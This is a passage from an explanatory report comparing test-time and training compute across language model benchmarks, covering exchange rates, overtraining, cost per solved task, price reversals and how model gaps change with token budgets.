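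On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to match models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Scores also leveled off as token use increased in every release period, and groups with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Newer models could use more tokens before their scores peaked, but their gains from each increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

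Two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model was trained with about nine times as much compute. It scored higher on every benchmark, but the benefit of longer reasoning varied widely between benchmarks. On SciCode, which tests programming for scientific problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to a customer, the smaller model gained more.

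These slopes are rough because each rests on only two points, low effort and high effort. A ratio of slopes can also be large simply because the smaller model hardly improved. Still, the larger model tended to have the steeper slope on harder benchmarks, which fits Snell and colleagues' results. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model was capable of handling the easier benchmarks.

Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks doesn't fit this evidence. The paper's reason is that larger models gain more per token on those tasks. But that means the smaller model falls further behind as both use more tokens, which makes inference a worse replacement for training there.

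### What the factor of 14 leaves out

Each curve in this analysis joins different models, so moving along it changes the model as well as the compute budget. Models that write a great deal have usually been trained to use long reasoning well. The analysis did not cut one model's training compute by a factor of ten and measure how many extra tokens it then needed. Averaging the top ten results in each group is also a problem, because the top ten of fifty are a more selective sample than the top ten of eleven. The training compute of most closed models is an estimate, and Ruiloba Portilla warns that the errors are large enough to affect the exchange rate between training and test-time compute.

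Release dates could matter just as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath. To score roughly 27%, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December. That is nearly a ninefold difference in eight months, compared with the factor of 14 that the GPQA Diamond comparison attributes to ten times more training compute. If the models in the 10²⁴ group were older on average, part of that factor of 14 reflects their age.

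Newer small models can bias the estimate in the other direction. Developers often train them to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, which is called distillation. The small model then benefits from the larger one's training, but its compute total may not include that training. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

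Counting tokens usually overstates the extra compute a smaller model uses, because each token takes less arithmetic than on a larger model. If a developer increases model size and training data in equal proportion, a model trained with ten times less compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.6 times as much arithmetic, which is 0.66 orders of magnitude instead of 1.16. The correction is smaller for gpt-oss because these models use only some of their parameters for each token, 3.6 billion in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger.

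But counting only arithmetic understates how much time a small model needs for long reasoning. To write each token, a model has to read stored data about all the earlier ones, and moving that data around a chip takes time. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this stored data shrinks much less than the model does. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs another 3.5 to store the data for 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has more than fifty times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes for the same length. The time spent reading the data also grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer 14 times longer can take far more than 14 times as long to write.

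When Sadhukhan and colleagues included this overhead, much of the apparent advantage of small models disappeared. For Qwen3 models below about 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger model was better than using longer reasoning or more attempts. In a second family, the threshold was 7 billion. These figures rely on estimated overhead for one type of Nvidia chip, and methods that let a model read only part of the stored data would reduce that overhead. The results still suggest that the exchange rate could be higher than the token ratio for long chains of thought, and is probably lower for short answers.

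The amount of training compute that test-time compute replaces also depends on the kind of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, while reinforcement learning has it practise tasks and rewards success. Ord compared the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement, and Epoch AI examines his comparison in its reply. Using 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more. By this estimate, 10 times more inference compute replaces 100 times more reinforcement learning compute, a far better rate than any of the estimates for pre-training.

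Epoch AI doubts that the figure is reliable, since it rests on a few points read off those unnumbered charts. In a separate, smaller-scale study, one reinforcement-learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. Reinforcement learning can also let a model solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before, largely by teaching it to use long outputs well. In such cases it moves the upright part of the L, and the old model's exchange rate is of little use for estimating the new one's.

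### Training a small model to make many attempts

A developer who knows before training a model that users will run a lot of inference can reduce total compute by putting more into training. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference over the model's lifetime. If ten times as much training compute allows the model to reach the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute, the company could use 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 units to 20. In general, if one order of magnitude of training compute can replace *c* orders of magnitude of inference compute, total compute is lowest when training gets *c* times as much as inference. If *c* is 1.16, training gets about 54% of the total.

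One way to move compute from inference into training is to train a smaller model for longer. The usual starting point is DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. Training on many more tokens than that, called overtraining, uses training compute inefficiently but produces a model that takes less compute to run. In an example from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data gives the same quality and reduces the total compute for training and use by 17%.

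That calculation assumes one answer per question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended it to repeated attempts in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They set one budget for training and another for inference, then looked for the best combination of model size, training data and number of attempts. An attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with *N* parameters and an inference budget of *C* can make *C*/(2*N*) attempts, and halving its size doubles that number.

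They fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and tested the models on eight simple tasks. The best choice was consistently a much smaller model trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. On LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9%, while the best conventionally trained model, with 455 million parameters, reached 27.3% on the same training and inference compute budgets. The small model had seen roughly 3,100 training tokens per parameter, against 21 for the larger one. By the formula above, it could make 27 attempts and the larger model about two.

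The advantage persisted after further training (fine-tuning) on three individual tasks, and the gap in percentage points widened on all of them. On science questions, an overtrained model with 84 million parameters scored 66.8%, compared with 57.6% for a conventional one with 347 million. Roberts and colleagues note that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, which may explain why the best models after fine-tuning were slightly less overtrained.

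All these scores measure coverage, so much of the benefit would disappear without a reliable way to choose the right attempt. The models are also tiny by current standards, and their answers are so short that the memory overhead in Sadhukhan and colleagues' analysis hardly matters. A developer planning for many short, checkable attempts has good reason to train a smaller model for longer, but the case is much weaker for reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

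Developers were overtraining models before these results appeared. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, and Google trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion, or about 860 per parameter. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, model size relative to the Chinchilla recommendation shrank by a factor of 0.58 per year. A small model that is cheap to run may therefore have been trained heavily, so its price is a poor guide to how much compute went into training it.

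Overtraining can also make inference more productive. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simple linear model in which extra training makes errors fall faster with each additional attempt, until the effect levels off. Up to that point, a planner who assumes a fixed exchange rate between training and test-time compute will put too little into training. Language models are much more complicated, but the gpt-oss results on SciCode are consistent with a similar effect.

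## Cheaper models against stronger ones, measured in dollars

A buyer needs the comparison in dollars, and a model's price depends on much more than the compute that went into it. Outside security, the fullest test of whether cheaper models can match stronger ones at equal cost is SELF-POT, the benchmark introduced in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* It counts the cost of every call, including those in which a model judges or criticises its own answers. The paper compares five low-cost reasoning models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5) with a stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had a single attempt at each task.

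### Four kinds of task, up to four times the budget

SELF-POT has 350 tasks: 60 competition math problems, 100 programming-contest problems, 160 multi-step jobs in simulated apps and 30 jobs in a computer terminal. The researchers fixed the set before running any test-time method on it and left out every task that a model had seen during development.

Each low-cost model first answered once, with a limit of 131,072 output tokens for a mathematics or programming problem and 393,216 for an app or terminal task. It then tried again with two and four times that limit. For mathematics and programming, twice the limit allowed two answers, and the harness kept one by a simple rule. Four times the limit allowed either three answers and a judging stage, in which the same model picked one, or a critique and revision of a single answer. Some actions in an app or terminal can't be undone, so for those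 tasks the models either drafted several plans and carried out only one, or stopped to review their progress every two turns.

Flash was the best of the five low-cost models in every domain. The table gives the number of tasks solved and the average cost per task, at DeepSeek's peak price.

| Tasks | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra compute | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
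| Mathematics (60) | 46, $0.051 | 52, $0.176 | 57, $0.103 |
| Programming (100) | 99, $0.013 | 99, $0.027 | 93, $0.028 |
| App workflows (160) | 78, $0.020 | 82, $0.020 | 148, $0.097 |
| Terminal (30) | 3, $0.307 | 3, $0.363 | 13, $1.930 |

### Mathematics: a 17-fold price gap shrinks to twofold

On mathematics, extra compute helped Flash solve six more problems, but it still solved five fewer than Opus and cost 70% more. Opus costs almost 17 times as much per output token, but one Opus answer cost only twice as much as one Flash answer. If output accounts for nearly all the cost of a short mathematics problem, Flash must have written about eight times as many tokens per answer. The judged method needs three Flash answers and a judging stage, so it cost more than a single Opus answer.

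Voting among the same three answers cost $0.144, which was less than judging them but still more than Opus, and it solved only 50 problems. Even perfect selection would not have matched Opus's accuracy, because Flash had a correct answer among its three on only 54 problems.

DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, which lowers the cost of the judged method to $0.088. At that price, Flash costs 15% less than Opus and solves 52 problems, while Opus solves 57. This is the closest the study comes to a comparison at equal cost. Each method ran only once per problem, so luck could explain part of the five-problem gap. It could also explain Flash's own gain of six problems, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the study's 44 comparisons.

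### Programming: a tie that owed nothing to extra compute

On programming, Flash solved 99 of the 100 problems in one attempt for less than half of what Opus cost. Opus solved 93, but six of its seven failed programs used numpy, a common numerical library that the grading environment did not have. Opus had a tool for running code in that environment but submitted the six programs without running them. When the researchers installed numpy, all six passed, raising Opus's score to 99 as well.

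Flash, the weaker model, clearly matches the stronger one here and costs less. But it did so without extra compute, which could have helped it solve at most one more problem. GPT-OSS is the better example of a model improving with compute. It rose from 91 to 97 by writing two programs for each problem and keeping the one that passed more of the examples printed with the problem. That is higher than Opus's original score of 93 but lower than its corrected 99, and at $0.052 a problem, GPT-OSS cost nearly twice as much as Opus.

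The low-cost models between them solved 419 of 500 programming problems with single answers. With the fourfold budget, which covered three answers and a judge, they solved 376, a fall of 8.6 percentage points, although the three answers included a correct program in 457 cases. Most of the losses happened because the judging stage returned no valid choice or never ran, and the harness then submitted nothing.

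Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points without another model call. Using the printed examples instead of a judge to choose a program raised the gain to 6.8 points and cut costs by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. Two candidates were enough for nearly all of that gain, since leaving out the third program lost only five correct answers.

GLM-5's result changed most. It solved 66 problems with one answer, 55 with the judge, 78 with the judge and the fallback, and 87 with the printed examples. Extra compute could therefore appear to harm GLM-5 or help it a great deal, depending on how one of the same three programs was chosen for each problem. The difference wouldn't matter much to a buyer, because GLM-5 cost $0.306 a problem when it solved 87, while Flash solved 99 at $0.013 a problem.

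### Agents that failed before they started

Opus scored 148 out of 160 on app workflows, far ahead of Flash's best of 82. Comparing plans lowered the average score of the five low-cost models, but the results for two of them provide almost no evidence about the value of planning. MiniMax failed to produce a plan or a choice of plan in the required format on 159 of 160 tasks, and GPT-OSS failed on 117 when it had the double allowance. Each of these failures ended the run. MiniMax's average cost fell from $0.094 to $0.001 a task because it hardly ever began the work.

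Formatting mattered in ordinary runs too. Qwen3-Next wrote 24% of its workflow tool calls as plain text, which the harness had to recognise and convert. Even with this conversion, it completed none of the 160 workflows in its single attempts, and it cost the same per task as Opus ($0.097). One of these models might perform much better in a harness built for it.

Flash's workflow results are more informative because its runs mostly worked. The run in which it compared two plans solved 34 tasks that its single attempt had failed, and failed 30 that the single attempt had solved. Together, the two runs completed 112 tasks, or 70%, for about $0.04 a task. Opus completed 92.5% but cost more than twice as much. The 70% is coverage, meaning it counts a task if either run completed it, so a user would need a way to tell which run had succeeded and a fresh copy of the apps for the second try. Both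 might be available in software testing, but usually not when an assistant is sending real emails.

Having Flash review its own progress every two turns reduced the number of workflows it solved from 78 to 55. This was one of the few differences in the study that remained statistically significant after correction.

Opus solved 13 of 30 terminal tasks, Flash solved 3, and the other four models solved none. As on workflows, Flash cost far less than Opus. Even its most expensive method cost $0.438 per terminal task, less than a quarter of Opus's $1.930. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* stops at four times the allowance for one attempt, so it doesn't show whether Flash would catch up on agent tasks at equal cost. It also didn't test whether Opus would improve with more compute.

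### Accounting tasks at $1 to $50

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests both cheap and expensive models at increasing spending caps of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. The five models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Meta's much cheaper Muse Spark 1.1. The 160 tasks involve month-end bookkeeping for ten invented companies, and each requires finding and reading an average of 7.5 files. The score is the share of items on an expert's checklist that the answer satisfies, averaged over three runs. In the table, the scores after the first row are calculated by adding the reported gains to the score at $1.

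| Cap per task | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 11.8% | 47.2% |
| $5 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| $10 | 48.5% | 51.8% |
| $50 | 55.2% | 51.9% |

Muse Spark scores higher than Fable under spending caps of up to $10, and Fable leads only under the $50 cap. Under that cap, Fable spent an average of $32.36 per run and Muse Spark $5.25, so Fable cost about six times as much for a lead of about three points. When each model actually spends roughly $5, Muse Spark, the cheaper model, scores about 52% and Fable about 42%.

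Fable's result at $1 mostly reflects how little it could read. The harness converted each dollar cap into a token cap at list prices, assuming that nine in ten tokens are input. One dollar allowed Fable about 71,000 tokens and Muse Spark 645,000. At that cap, Fable scored zero on 38.8% of tasks. Muse Spark gained less than five points across the whole range of caps, so its position is due much more to cheap tokens and a good starting score than to computing for longer.

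The benchmark's task selection may have helped Meta's Muse Spark. The designers kept the companies on which earlier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored worst, but didn't use any Meta model to select them. Benchek and colleagues doubt that this affected the order, since Fable still came first in their main ranking, but it could have narrowed Fable's lead. The score also gives partial credit. In the main runs, no model got more than 2.6% of tasks completely right in all eight attempts, so neither Fable nor Muse Spark could do the bookkeeping unsupervised.

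Dollar comparisons also usually leave out the user's time. Sun and colleagues valued it at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and found that waiting made up over 80% of the total cost of running GPT-5.6-terra on terminal tasks. In the main accounting runs, Muse Spark took 81 minutes on average and Fable took 22. At that wage, the extra 59 minutes would cost about $33, more than the $27 that Muse Spark saves under the $50 cap. This is closer to a worst case for Muse Spark than an estimate, because the times come from runs with a different limit and few accountants would do nothing else while they waited.

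### Cost per solved task

Dividing the total bill by the number of tasks solved gives a simple measure of value, but it favours models that solve only the easier tasks. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 healthcare tasks for agents, provides an example with two models from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 38 tasks for $136.15, or $3.58 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 43 for $353.89, or $8.23 each. Sonnet is much better value by this measure, but a hospital that needed the five additional solutions would pay about $44 for each. The comparison doesn't show whether Sonnet could have found them for the same money.

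The differences are far larger on long jobs. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 terminal tasks and counted a task as solved if a model earned at least 95% of full marks. These four models had the best results for their cost.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hunyuan hy4 | 15 | $3.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | $32.09 |
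| GPT-5.6-sol | 32 | $67.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | $397.16 |

Hy4 cost $19 per solved task and Astra cost $838. Astra solved five more tasks than GPT-5.6-sol, but its total bill was about $25,000 higher, or $5,000 for each additional task. For the price of one Astra run, a user could run hy4 107 times, but nobody has measured how many tasks those runs would solve. Hy4 is slow, completing fewer than 80 steps in three hours, so the time limit held down its cost. Several of the researchers work at Tencent, which develops hy4, and this is another reason to want an independent test.

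The time limit also affects which model looks like good value. If the test had stopped after one hour, hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth, while Astra would have kept nearly all its solutions. Across all the models, the first hour accounted for only 18% of spending, because every later step resends a longer history. If Astra's spending followed that pattern, stopping it after an hour would have cut its cost to about $71 a task, close to what GPT-5.6-sol cost for the full three hours. These figures leave out the discounts that providers give for text a model has already processed, so they probably overstate the cost of the later hours.

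Requiring a model to succeed every time can change the cost ranking again. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6-sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at $0.127, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. When the researchers divided each model's bill by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 attempts, Astra rose to second, at $7.45 per task, and GPT-5.6-sol fell to third. A company that can't check each result may therefore find Astra the cheaper choice, even though it costs more per successful attempt.

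That pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a task solved in all three attempts cost $0.31 with Gemini 3 Flash and $2.67 with Claude Opus 4.6. But three successes are much easier than 20, and Gemini solved only 48.4% of tasks in all three attempts, compared with 70.8% for Opus.

### When the cheaper model has the larger bill

All these comparisons use measured spending because the price per token predicts it poorly. In SELF-POT, GLM-5's listed prices are a quarter of Opus's for input and about a sixth for output. With a single attempt at each task, GLM-5 nevertheless cost more than Opus on mathematics, programming and workflows, and solved fewer tasks in all three.

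Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared the costs of every pair of models on each set. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but running all nine sets cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2. In a revised version with 12 sets of tasks, including some for agents, they found reversals in 32% of comparisons.

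The main cause of these reversals was the number of reasoning tokens. On one competition problem that both models answered correctly, Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 used 461. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without reasoning tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared. The cost of a particular question is also hard to predict, because one run used up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens as another run of the same model on the same question.

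The study used one reasoning setting per model and, as *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out, analysed cost separately from quality. The model with the larger bill may have solved more tasks, so a price reversal doesn't by itself show that it was worse value. But sorting models into cheap and expensive tiers by list price will often put them in the wrong order of actual cost.

Prices can also change much faster than models do. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracked the ratio of reasoning models' price per token to that of other models. The ratio fell from 83 to 0.51 within two quarters, which the paper attributes to competition from the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's off-peak discount similarly changes the cost comparison for the mathematics results in SELF-POT. At peak prices, Flash with three answers and a judge costs more than Opus and solves fewer problems. At half price,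 it solves the same 52 problems and becomes a reasonable cheaper option.

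## Whether larger budgets narrow or widen the gap between models

If the budget for each mathematics problem were a hundred times larger, Flash might catch up with Opus, or Opus might pull further ahead. The outcome depends on how each model's success rate changes as the budget grows.

### Four patterns

As the budget grows, a strong model's lead over a weak one can shrink, stay the same, widen or reverse. The numbers in this table are invented.

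| Pattern | Lead at 100,000 tokens | Lead at 1 million | Lead at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converging | 30 points | 15 points | 2 points |
| Parallel | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Diverging | 5 points | 15 points | 30 points |
| Crossing | −10 points | 0 points | 10 points |

If the models' performance curves converge as the budget grows, the tiers differ mainly in price, and either model gives nearly the same results at a large budget. If the curves are parallel, the stronger model leads whenever the budgets are equal, but the weaker one can still overtake it with a much larger budget. Diverging curves are the best evidence for capability tiers, and they also mean that a test with a small budget understates the difference between the models at larger budgets.

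If the curves cross, the models' ranking depends on the budget. In the accounting tests, Muse Spark led Fable under caps of up to $10 and trailed it under the $50 cap. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, describes a similar pattern in which agents do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones.

The first three patterns can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a model with a budget of *b* tokens solves a share *b*/(*b* + *h*) of the tasks, so that *h* is the budget at which it solves half of them. If *h* is 1 million tokens for the strong model and 10 million for the weak one, the weak model always needs ten times as many tokens to reach the same score. But the strong model's lead is 8 percentage points at 100,000 tokens, 52 at about 3 million and 8 again at 100 million. The gap would therefore appear to widen in a test that stopped at 3 million tokens and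 to narrow in one that started there.

METR distinguishes two ways to compare models: by their scores at a fixed expenditure, and by the expenditure they need to reach a fixed score. In its example, the lead in score changes with the budget, while the expenditure needed differs by a factor of ten at every score. The second measure would be enough if new models only reached the same scores for less money, but METR sees some reason to believe that they also reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price.

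In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research proposes that a model's costs at first rise in proportion to the length of the task, much as a person's would, and that each further gain then becomes more expensive. It expects a more capable model to be slightly cheaper from the start and its costs to stay proportional up to longer tasks. The charts illustrate this hypothesis with made-up data and do not test it.

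### Cut-offs that create steps and hide gaps

A benchmark that marks each answer pass or fail can make steady progress look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version, in which a model's underlying score rises smoothly with its scale *s*:

*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*

A model passes if its score, *z*, is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70 and four successive models score 50, 60, 69 and 71. Only the last improvement, the smallest of the three, changes the result from fail to pass. A fifth model that scored 95 would look no better than the fourth, because both pass.

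A budget limit can also create or hide a gap between models. If one model needs 2 million tokens for a task and another needs 3 million, only the first can finish under a limit of 2.5 million. Neither can finish under a limit of 1 million, and both can under a limit of 10 million, so those limits hide the difference. AISI found that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. But a high limit can make models harder to measure. METR quotes AISI as explaining that, without a limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on AISI's security tasks were too high to calculate how long a task each model could handle.

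Even without a cut-off, the scale can determine whether a gap seems to close. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares error rates, which cannot fall below zero, with task horizons, which have no upper limit. A 50% task horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. If a model gets each of a task's *n* independent steps wrong with probability *ε*, it completes the task with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, so its 50% horizon is about 0.69/*ε* steps.

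If two models get 2% and 1% of steps wrong, and extra compute cuts both rates to a tenth, the gap between their error rates narrows from 1 percentage point to 0.1. But their horizons, the number of steps each has a 50% chance of completing without error, rise from 34 and 69 to 346 and 693, so the gap in steps grows about tenfold. The stronger model's horizon remains about twice the weaker model's.

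### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about model size and training compute. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defines emergent abilities as those that large language models have and small ones lack. He notes that they are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. If such abilities are common, there is good reason to divide models into capability tiers.

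Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the apparent jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. In arithmetic, for example, a sum with one wrong digit scores the same as a wild guess under such a measure. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, its chance of getting all ten digits of an answer right is *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 points to the final score, but raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32.

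Wei replied, according to Quanta Magazine, that in arithmetic the right answer is what matters. This is a good defence of the measure, since an accountant can't use a nearly correct sum, but it doesn't show that anything changed suddenly inside the model.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offered more direct evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four sets of exam questions and mathematics problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily. For the exam questions, the turning point remained when Du and colleagues measured performance by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which changes continuously.

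Other work has also found jumps with continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models repeatedly from different random starting points, and their results on an addition task fell into clusters even with a continuous error score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the range of scores by the median step between them. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a median step of 10, so they would get an emergence score of 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step is 70 points.

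Schaeffer and colleagues therefore explain many reported jumps, but probably not all. Du and colleagues' result also gives little support to tiers based on model size. Their models scored the same at the same loss regardless of size, so a small model trained on enough text could also cross the threshold.

### Seven benchmarks at up to 100 million tokens

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen et al., AISI, June 2026) contains the widest comparison of success curves. Its main experiment ran six models on five benchmarks with the same harness. The models were three releases of Anthropic's Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (5, 5.2 and 5.4). Earlier AISI results on two security benchmarks brought the total to 12 models, but only two were tested on all seven benchmarks.

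Each run had a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The harness summarised older turns when the history grew too long. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of those runs, the harness returned whether each answer was correct or how many points it had earned. In the other half, it only acknowledged the submission. All the security runs had feedback.

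McFadyen and colleagues then measured how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published tests typically use and their own limit. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested limit (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
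| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets are already large. TerminalBench's limit was only 1.4 times the typical maximum, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. Its gain per tenfold increase is a rough figure because it comes from a short stretch of the curve. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. The questions may depend on medical knowledge that longer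 reasoning can't supply, but the harness or the grading could also be responsible.

Feedback on wrong answers mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. A user with a hard exam question usually has no one to point out wrong answers, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use. Even that figure is generous, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model could not identify it.

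AISI gave ten models 71 capture-the-flag tasks, small security exercises in which an agent must find a hidden string, with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at the limit. Five models also tried The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off, apparently because it had run out of steps it could complete. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had also levelled off, but it had already completed most of the 32 steps.

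McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as "still improving" if it rose by at least 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the final doubling. That threshold is low, because with five runs at each of 71 tasks, two extra successes in that doubling were enough to meet it. AISI found that about 8% of its security tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, which is better evidence that large budgets matter.

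### Where newer models pull ahead

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how steeply each curve rose once the model had begun to solve tasks. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the rank correlations they report imply that the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 pairs. On capture-the-flag tasks, it did so in nearly every pair. The curves on these three benchmarks diverge. On the other three benchmarks, the newer model had the steeper curve in only seven to nine of the 15 pairs, about what chance would produce.

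The gap widens most clearly on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off while the later ones mostly kept improving. But the test used only 12 problems, so each is worth about 8 percentage points, and newer models may have seen some of the problems in training. The capture-the-flag result is also uncertain, because none of the curves had flattened by 50 million tokens and some older models may not have reached the steepest part of theirs.

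How much a larger budget widens the gap depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. On the same security tasks, AISI estimated models' task horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the frontier horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The difference grew from about 80 minutes to about 10 hours, but the ratio grew only from about 3 to 3.5. Across all the frontier models of the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger limit, so newer models gained proportionally more.

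To find out what newer models did better, McFadyen and colleagues split progress into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for those tasks, and reliability is how often it solves them. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on tasks of average difficulty.

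| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens needed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | 75% fewer | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | 33% fewer | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | 49% fewer | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | 19% fewer | +10 points |

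McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models mainly solve more tasks, and solve them more reliably, rather than doing the same work with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, the increase in tasks solved was largest among the hardest tasks. Efficiency still improved a lot in security, where the newest model needed about a quarter of the tokens, or about 40% on the 27 tasks that every model could solve.

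Whether a gain counts as reach or efficiency also depends on the token limit. If an old model would need 80 million tokens for a task that a new one solves with 20 million, the difference counts as reach under a limit of 50 million. Gains in reach are therefore better evidence of a higher ceiling where the older models had already levelled off, as on FrontierMath, than where they were still improving.

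Individual tasks can also behave quite differently from the average. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies fairly little between successful runs on a logarithmic scale. Success on one task therefore rises quite sharply around a particular budget, and the overall curve is smooth because it combines tasks that need different budgets. They also found it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model would solve. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

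### One long run or ten short ones

The gap between the same models can widen when each spends its budget on one long run and narrow when each splits it among several shorter runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full token limit with ten runs at a tenth of that limit, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. The ten shorter runs raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. They added about 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on each of the other two benchmarks.

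On all five benchmarks, older models tended to gain more from the shorter runs, which narrowed the gap. Three of the four newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Older models had more failures left to correct, but their gains depend on having a way to identify the successful run. Where one exists, comparing single runs will make the newer model's lead look larger than it would be with several runs.

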